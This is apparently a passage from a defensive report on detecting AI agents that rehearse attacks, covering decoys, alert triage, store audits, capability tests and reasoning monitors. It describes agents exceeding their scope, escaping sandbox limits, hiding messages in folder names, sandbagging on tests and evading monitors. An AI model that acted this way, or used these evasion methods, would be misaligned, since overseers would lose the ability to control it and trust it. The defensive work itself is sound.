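In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) carried out the first systematic test of the approach. They collected eight sets of alerts, all containing simulated attacks, from one company and four test networks. Their software ranked each alert by a weighted mix of five signals: its severity, how many other alerts occurred on the same machine around the same time, how many different kinds there were, how rare the alert was, and how irregular its timing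 was. They tested the ranking on each set using weights taken from the other seven.

The average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. The set where true alerts were rarest had 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the true alerts, while ranking by severity alone would have put about 29 there. An analyst would still have had to read about 919 alerts to find those 43, a precision of just under 5%, compared with 0.5% across the whole set.

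The signals that worked best are poorly suited to detecting rehearsal. The strongest was the variety of alerts within an hour, followed by the number within a minute. An intruder moving through a network produces bursts of alerts, but so does a coding agent retrying a blocked download. An agent that rehearses by opening one payroll table every hundred tasks produces no burst, so the ranking would probably place it below the harmless coding agent.

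Rarity did no better than chance, though it seems more promising for rehearsal. That result applies only to short periods, because the researchers compared each alert with at most one day of other alerts. Microsoft Sentinel's first-use signal, by comparison, uses 180 days of history. Yang and colleagues, who had four years of alerts, found that rare patterns could help separate true attacks from the rest.

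### Ranking alerts by what led to them

A system can also rank an alert by the events around it. NoDoze, which Wajih Ul Hassan and colleagues presented in 2019, builds a provenance graph for each alert and scores each event in it by how often it has occurred elsewhere in the company. It combines the scores along each chain of events and ranks the alert by how unusual the whole chain is. An alert about a program opening a sensitive file would rank low if a routine nightly backup had started the program, and high if an email attachment had.

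In a trial at a corporate research laboratory, the researchers estimated that a cut-off on this score would remove 84% of false alarms and save analysts more than 90 hours a week. In the worked example, a reduction that large would leave 16 of the 100 daily false alerts. If the cut-off kept all ten real alerts, precision would be 38% and reading the day's alerts would take 6.5 hours.

It is unclear whether NoDoze would keep the true alarms. It treats a chain of events as harmless if the chain is common, so, like peer comparison, it could miss a probing habit that every copy of a model shares.

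### Suppression lists

The easiest response to a rule that raises too many false alarms is to add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular program, account or file. Analysts usually have good reasons for adding exclusions, but they seldom review them later. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules. They counted 1,642 changes that added exclusions and only 304 that removed them. They estimated that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later.

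The maintainers did not review the riskier exclusions any sooner. An exclusion lasted about as long when its rule was the only one in the collection covering an attack technique as when other rules covered it too. Dhananjeyan and U suggest this is because people review a rule when it goes off, and an exclusion stops it from going off. They also found that a program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on file paths by choosing the right name or location for a file. The software they used to identify exclusions agreed well, though not perfectly, with one author's hand labels. Companies' private exclusion lists might look different.

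If the invoice agent's visits to its permissions page cause 20 harmless alerts a week, an analyst might exclude that agent from the rule entirely. The rule would then also miss the agent's first query to the payroll table. A safer exclusion would cover only visits to that page that follow a refused query, and would expire when the model changes. The company should also keep counting excluded events so that a CUSUM chart can still detect an increase.

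Rewriting the rule can be better than excluding cases from it. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) attributes much of analysts' unnecessary work to rules that are too general. It also cites the criticism that machine-learning tools that sort alerts afterwards are "end of pipe" solutions. For the invoice agent, a more specific rule would compare each query with the list of tables that its type of task requires.

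### Triage by AI models

An AI model can screen every alert before an analyst reads it. This is easier than the original rule's task because 9% of alerts are real, while only 0.1% of tasks contain rehearsal. If the model passed on 95% of real alerts and 10% of false ones, analysts would receive about 20 alerts a day, roughly half of them real, and could read them in five hours.

Those rates are assumptions, and there is little published evidence about real ones. Intezer's system automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts and sent 5.4% to a person, leaving the rest for follow-up. That saves a lot of work, but Fishbein doesn't report how many alerts the system closed by mistake. The system classified only 79.8% of the alerts as benign, so it must have closed at least 1.9% of all the alerts, or nearly 1,400, without classifying them that way.

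Rehearsal would be hard for a triage model to detect because the steps are designed to look routine, and the judge model in the Commit0 case had already mistaken copied answers for routine work. A triage model built on the same model as the agents might also judge what is normal in the same way they do. A company could measure how often the triage model misses rehearsal by mixing known cases into the alerts and having people reread a random sample of the alerts it closes.

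### Missed cases

A company can reduce false alarms to zero by turning the rule off, so it has to weigh them against the cases it would miss. A rehearsal task is also missed if nobody reads its alert. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. An analyst with eight hours a day can read 32 of the 110 alerts, so 71% remain uninvestigated. If the analyst picks alerts at random, they will find about three of the ten rehearsal tasks, even if the rule detects all ten.

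A stricter rule could do almost as well with far less work. If it caught only 20% of rehearsal tasks but wrongly flagged just 0.05% of ordinary ones, it would produce seven alerts a day, two of them real. The analyst could read all seven in under two hours.

Missing 80% of cases would be unacceptable for an attack that does its damage at once, but rehearsal depends on repetition, which gives the defender more chances to catch it. If an agent rehearsed once a day and the rule had a 20% chance of catching it each time, the chance of missing it 30 days in a row would be about 0.1%.

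That calculation fails if the rule cannot recognise the agent's method, because it will then miss every attempt. Four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues examined were undetectable from the network alerts, so no change of threshold would have revealed them. Ignoring minor alerts can also mean missing real incidents. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* covered more than 25 million alerts and found that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert that a tool had labelled low-severity or informational. On computers and other endpoints, the share was nearly 2%. Intezer sells a service that reads such alerts, but the figures are low enough to be plausible.

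Missed cases are also much harder to measure than false alarms. Analysts discover false alarms by reading flagged tasks, but nobody reads the unflagged ones. Overall accuracy does not reveal the misses either, because most tasks are harmless. In the example, a rule that never flagged anything would still classify about 99.9% of tasks correctly. If the actual rule missed five rehearsal tasks a day, they would be among about 9,900 unflagged ones. At 15 minutes each, a reviewer choosing at random would need about 500 hours to find one. Planting known cases and counting how many the rule catches, as the red team did for PRODIGAL, takes much less time, but it measures only the kinds of rehearsal that the testers think to plant.

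## Checks that do not depend on a baseline

Rules that flag unusual access raise many false alerts because ordinary agents do many unusual things. A company can avoid most of this problem by using a signal that ordinary work almost never triggers. If one harmless task in 100,000 triggers it, a company running 10,000 tasks a day gets one false alert every ten days. If one task a day contains rehearsal and the signal catches a fifth of those, it also produces two correct alerts in that time, so two-thirds of its alerts are real. At the same base rate, a rule that caught every case but also flagged 1% of ordinary tasks would be right in only about 1% of its alerts.

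A check needs no history of normal behaviour if the company knows in advance that no task should trigger its signal. Such a check works on an agent's first day, even if every copy of the model has the same bad habit. Decoys come closest to meeting this condition. Narrow permissions, audits of stored notes, capability tests and reasoning monitors leave more innocent explanations to rule out, but they can detect rehearsal that never touches a decoy.

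### Decoys

A decoy is a planted credential, file or service that no legitimate task needs. For the invoice agent, the company could add a table of invented salaries to the database, or leave a plausible password in a settings file. The database raises an alert when anyone queries the table or tries the password. It is better to trigger the alert when someone tries to log in than when something reads the file, because backup and search software reads files all the time.

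Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend placing decoys outside every agent's authorised scope, so that any agent that touches one has exceeded its scope. The alert doesn't show whether an outsider hijacked the agent, an employee reconfigured it, or it drifted out of scope by itself. They also warn that decoys catch only the intruders who touch them.

How often that happens depends on what the agent is looking for. Suppose invoice work uses six of the database's 50 tables and the company adds six decoys. The agent then has no need for 44 of the real tables or any of the decoys. If it opens ten of these 50 unneeded tables at random over several months, it has a 76% chance of opening at least one decoy, but that chance is zero if it opens only the real payroll table.

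Most of the evidence on decoys comes from human intruders. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an experiment with more than 130 professional testers. All those who attacked a network containing decoys set off a decoy alert before exploiting a real machine. They had little time and no live defenders to fear, which probably made them less cautious than real intruders. In an earlier case study, a three-person team read the decoy system's manual beforehand and still found the decoys hard to identify. But the team avoided raising alerts by switching to slower methods, which a rehearsing agent would also have time to use.

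Companies that sell decoys have begun testing them on AI attackers. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports 951 attack runs by ten models in a test cloud account run by one such company, Tracebit. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, a decoy raised an alert before the attack succeeded, with a median warning of eight minutes. The agents in this test had to search widely to take over the account, while an agent that makes one extra call per hundred tasks searches far less.

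An independent test shows how much placement matters. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, gave a small model a mock records service with a real leaked key on one page and decoys elsewhere. In both sessions with decoys, the model took the real key, exported the records in six calls and never touched a decoy. Ghifiardi then ran a second small model 20 times in each of three set-ups:

| Set-up | Runs in which the agent exported records | Runs in which the service cut the agent off |
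|---|---|---|
| Real key on the page | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Decoy key on the page | 0 of 20 | 19 |

All of the prevention came from removing the leak, and the decoy added detection. The agent used the decoy because it was placed where the agent was already looking. A decoy table should therefore appear on the invoice agent's permissions page, since an agent mapping its own access would read that page first.

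#### Agents that take the bait by accident

The low false-alarm rate depends on legitimate users leaving decoys alone, and agents are less reliable about this than people. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the page with the decoy key, used that key instead of its own and lost its access. A second legitimate agent saw the decoy and ignored it. Two agents are too few to estimate a rate, but even a low rate would matter. If one ordinary task in 1,000 touched a decoy, the company would get ten false alerts a day, as many as there are rehearsal tasks in the worked example.

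Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI agent or MCP client connecting* acknowledges that a company's approved coding agents will eventually trip a decoy. Tracebit's product labels alerts from approved agents and steers those agents away from the decoys. That makes sense for catching outsiders but would defeat the purpose here, because the approved agent is the suspect and steering it away could teach it where the decoys are. It is better to run the agents on known tasks first, move any decoy that ordinary work touches, and respond to later alerts with something reversible, such as blocking the client for 15 minutes, as Ghifiardi's system did.

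The quality of a decoy also matters. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that a fake credential with a generic name can be valid in form and still look wrong to a skilled attacker, because real credentials carry details of the organisation around them. It tries to generate such details automatically. However, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. That may not last, since Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports that more capable models are already harder to deceive.

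Companies also have to decide whether to tell agents that decoys exist. Nine in ten organisations prefer to keep them secret, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, an article on trials by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In Tracebit's tests, a hint that deception might be present cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%. A warning may therefore prevent some probing, but the company would then learn less about whether its agents probe.

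### Narrow permissions and declared scope

If the invoice agent's login can read all 50 tables, the database allows a query to the payroll table and logs it like any other. If the company instead issues a credential for each task that covers only the six tables the task needs, the database refuses the same query and logs the refusal, so reviewers don't have to judge for themselves whether the query was necessary.

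Narrow permissions also remove some innocent causes of stray access, provided the agent is told what they are. Suppose listing the permitted tables in the task instructions cuts stray access from 1% of ordinary tasks to 0.05%. The company then gets five false alerts a day instead of 100. If the ten rehearsal tasks still reach outside the list, two-thirds of the alerts are real. These rates are invented, but a company can measure its own by giving the list to only half its agents.

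At the other extreme, the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, describes coding agents that run with a developer's full permissions and no approval step. These agents can install packages, write to any file and change the systems that build the company's software. Because almost nothing they do is out of bounds, few of their attempts are informative.

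Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has added several independent controls that alert staff when a research workload tries to get around its restrictions on outbound connections, even if the attempt fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took similar steps after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

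A refused request can come from an agent that is trying too hard to finish its job. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, describes agents doing document research, writing assistance and backup maintenance in a simulated office network. Nobody told them to attack anything, yet some looked for vulnerabilities and raised their own privileges. An investigator should therefore check what happened just before the refused request. A request for the payroll table right after the invoice table went offline may be a clumsy workaround. The same request is much harder to explain if the task was going smoothly.

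Someone other than the agent has to write the scope. The easiest source is a template for each type of task, and an agent that needs more access can request it with a reason, which goes into the record. An agent can still rehearse inside its scope, for instance by testing how many failed queries to the invoice table trigger an alarm. It can also learn where the limits are from refusals. The database can reveal less by giving the same reply for a forbidden table as for one that doesn't exist.

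### Comparing the stores before and after a task

An agent gains nothing from a probe if it forgets the results, so it is worth directly checking the places where it could store them. Software copies each store before and after a task and lists the differences. A reviewer then checks whether the task could have produced each new item and whether later tasks of the same type could use it. In an invoice agent's notes, "Customer 4,410 wants invoices as one file" passes both checks, but a list of tables the agent can read fails the second.

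The before-and-after comparison has to cover the whole service, not only the contents of files. OpenAI's agents wrote their first notes as text files on Artifactory, the package service, but after the rebuild they put messages in folder names. Redwood Research published one of these names, in which an agent asks another about its research and mentions that its own task is impossible. An audit that only read file contents would have missed it. In the July outage, responders also found new code repositories, plugins and changed settings. A comparison of the whole service would show all of these changes, and a service that only supplies packages to agents should hardly change during a task.

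Many coding tools load a standing file of instructions into every session. OWASP warns that an agent can edit this file and so steer all its later work. The simplest defence is to remove the agent's permission to write to the file, and then treat any attempted edit as a warning sign.

Planted strings make the audit more exact. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a test that hides fake credentials in an agent's workspace. Each ends in six random characters, which gives about 2.2 billion possible endings, so a match is almost never a coincidence. The test software searches nine output channels for the strings and, in multi-session tests, records the session where each first appeared. A company could put a different string in each table that invoice work doesn't need. If one turned up in the notes file, the company would know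 which table the agent had read and in which task it had saved the result.

String matching misses anything the agent has put in its own words, so a person or a model also has to read the notes. This is a manageable amount of reading. If one task in ten adds a 30-word note, 10,000 tasks a day produce 30,000 words, which take about two hours to read, and software can put notes that mention systems outside the task's scope at the top. Short-lived messages are harder to catch. If one agent leaves a message and another deletes it before the first agent's task ends, the two copies of the store will match, and only the service's access log will show the exchange. This method cannot check model weights at all.

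### Repeated capability tests

A company can instead test an agent's abilities at intervals and look for gains that nothing else explains. The tests should cover skills that rehearsal would improve, such as finding every readable table in a copy of the company's network or getting a refused request through a filter.

Model updates are the most common innocent cause of a gain, and they can be large. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of one model solved a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, a month after the model's launch. A company therefore has to test the old and new models both with and without their accumulated notes. An invented set of success rates shows how to read the results:

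| | Empty notes | Notes from 90 days of work |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 32% |
| New model | 45% | 57% |

The update accounts for the rise from 30% to 45%. Notes added only two percentage points for the old model but 12 for the new one, a difference worth investigating. Ordinary work could still be the cause, since an agent learns about a database by using it. To check, reviewers can delete every note that no assigned task required and run the test again. If the 12-point gain disappears, the deleted notes were responsible.

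Differences this small are easy to confuse with chance. In the tests Shah reports, the model solved one simulated attack in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but not to estimate precisely how often it succeeds. These results are consistent with true success rates of about 31% to 83% for the first attack and 11% to 60% for the second. A company would need about 350 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 40%. That many runs would be practical for a five-minute database search but not for a network attack that takes hours.

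A model that recognises a test and has a reason to hide an ability could fail on purpose, and the company would see no gain. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra lists test awareness among the limits on its alignment results. Comparing the same model with and without its notes reduces the problem, because both versions can recognise the test equally well. The comparison still fails if the notes contain advice about tests.

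An agent can also score too well by cheating. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding random values in parts of the test environment that an honest solver never needs to see. If the agent's answer contains one of these values, the score is not a valid measure of ability, but it is informative that the agent went looking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that such a match is a warning sign but doesn't prove intent, because a fault in the test can produce the same result.

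### Reasoning monitors

A reasoning monitor is a model that reads another model's written reasoning and actions and flags anything concerning. Unlike the other checks, it can reveal the purpose of a call. The invoice agent's visit to its permissions page is a precaution if the agent has just written that it wants to confirm it can export files, but rehearsal if it has written that the list of permissions might be useful later.

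OpenAI has expanded this kind of monitoring since the July incident and wants it to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity in July and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

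The statement is plausible because those agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, the company that built the monitor made this judgement in hindsight, after studying the incident closely. Paging someone helps only if that person acts, so the new rule that staff should pause when in doubt may matter as much as the monitor.

Quiet rehearsal would be harder to detect by monitoring a model's reasoning. A model needs to write out a plan for a long attack, but it can add one query to an invoice task without writing anything about it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can reason without writing down their steps and how well they can control what they write. Stronger base models and some design changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase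 control over what is written. The researchers call their measures of these abilities imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and added monitoring to all tool use in Astra's public deployment.

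Reasoning monitors also make mistakes, so unlike decoys, they are subject to the base-rate problem. They are more useful as a second check on tasks that a decoy, a refused request or a store audit has already flagged.

### Planting known cases

A company can find out how much these checks miss by planting harmless actions that resemble rehearsal, at a rate it chooses, and counting how many are caught. For example, a small team could secretly instruct some agents to query a table of invented salaries, open the permissions page for no reason, or save a useless fact about the network in their notes. The team keeps a sealed list of these tasks. Analysts treat every alert as real and consult the list only after reaching a decision. Otherwise, they will start to dismiss real alerts as drills.

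Ten planted cases a day among 10,000 tasks would match the base rate in the worked example. The team then measures three things:

- share caught: planted cases that an analyst correctly identified, divided by all planted cases;
- delay: the time from the planted action to the analyst's decision;
- false alarms: alerts on unplanted tasks that turn out to be harmless, per day and per check.

To test the slow methods, the team can start planting ten flagged tasks a day on a secret date and measure how long the fleet-wide CUSUM chart takes to respond. The expected delay is about ten days. If the delay averages 40 days over repeated trials, the recorded baseline or its spread is probably wrong. Afterwards, the team has to remove the planted notes from the agents' stores and the planted tasks from any data used for baselines or training. Otherwise the exercise could teach the agents the behaviour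 it imitates.

Suppose the checks catch every planted case. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. It gives an upper limit on the miss rate with 95% confidence:

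| Planted cases, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as | Time needed at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 2 days |
| 60 | 5% | 6 days |
| 300 | 1% | 30 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 days |

Ghifiardi similarly found no exports in 20 runs and calculates, by a slightly different method, that the true rate could be as high as 16.1%, or about one in six. A single miss in 300 planted cases raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

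The rule also applies to false alarms. To support the claim that a decoy misfires in fewer than one harmless task in 100,000, a company needs 300,000 harmless tasks with no false alerts. The fleet in the example would take 30 days to complete that many.

All these limits assume that real rehearsal resembles the planted cases. Three hundred copies of the same query to the same fake table test one method of rehearsal thoroughly, but no others. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. A company should therefore report the share caught separately for each method, and have people who did not build the checks invent new methods. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) goes further and proposes that independent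 evaluators work inside an AI developer and test whether its monitors cover every internal use of its models, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether they can be trusted.
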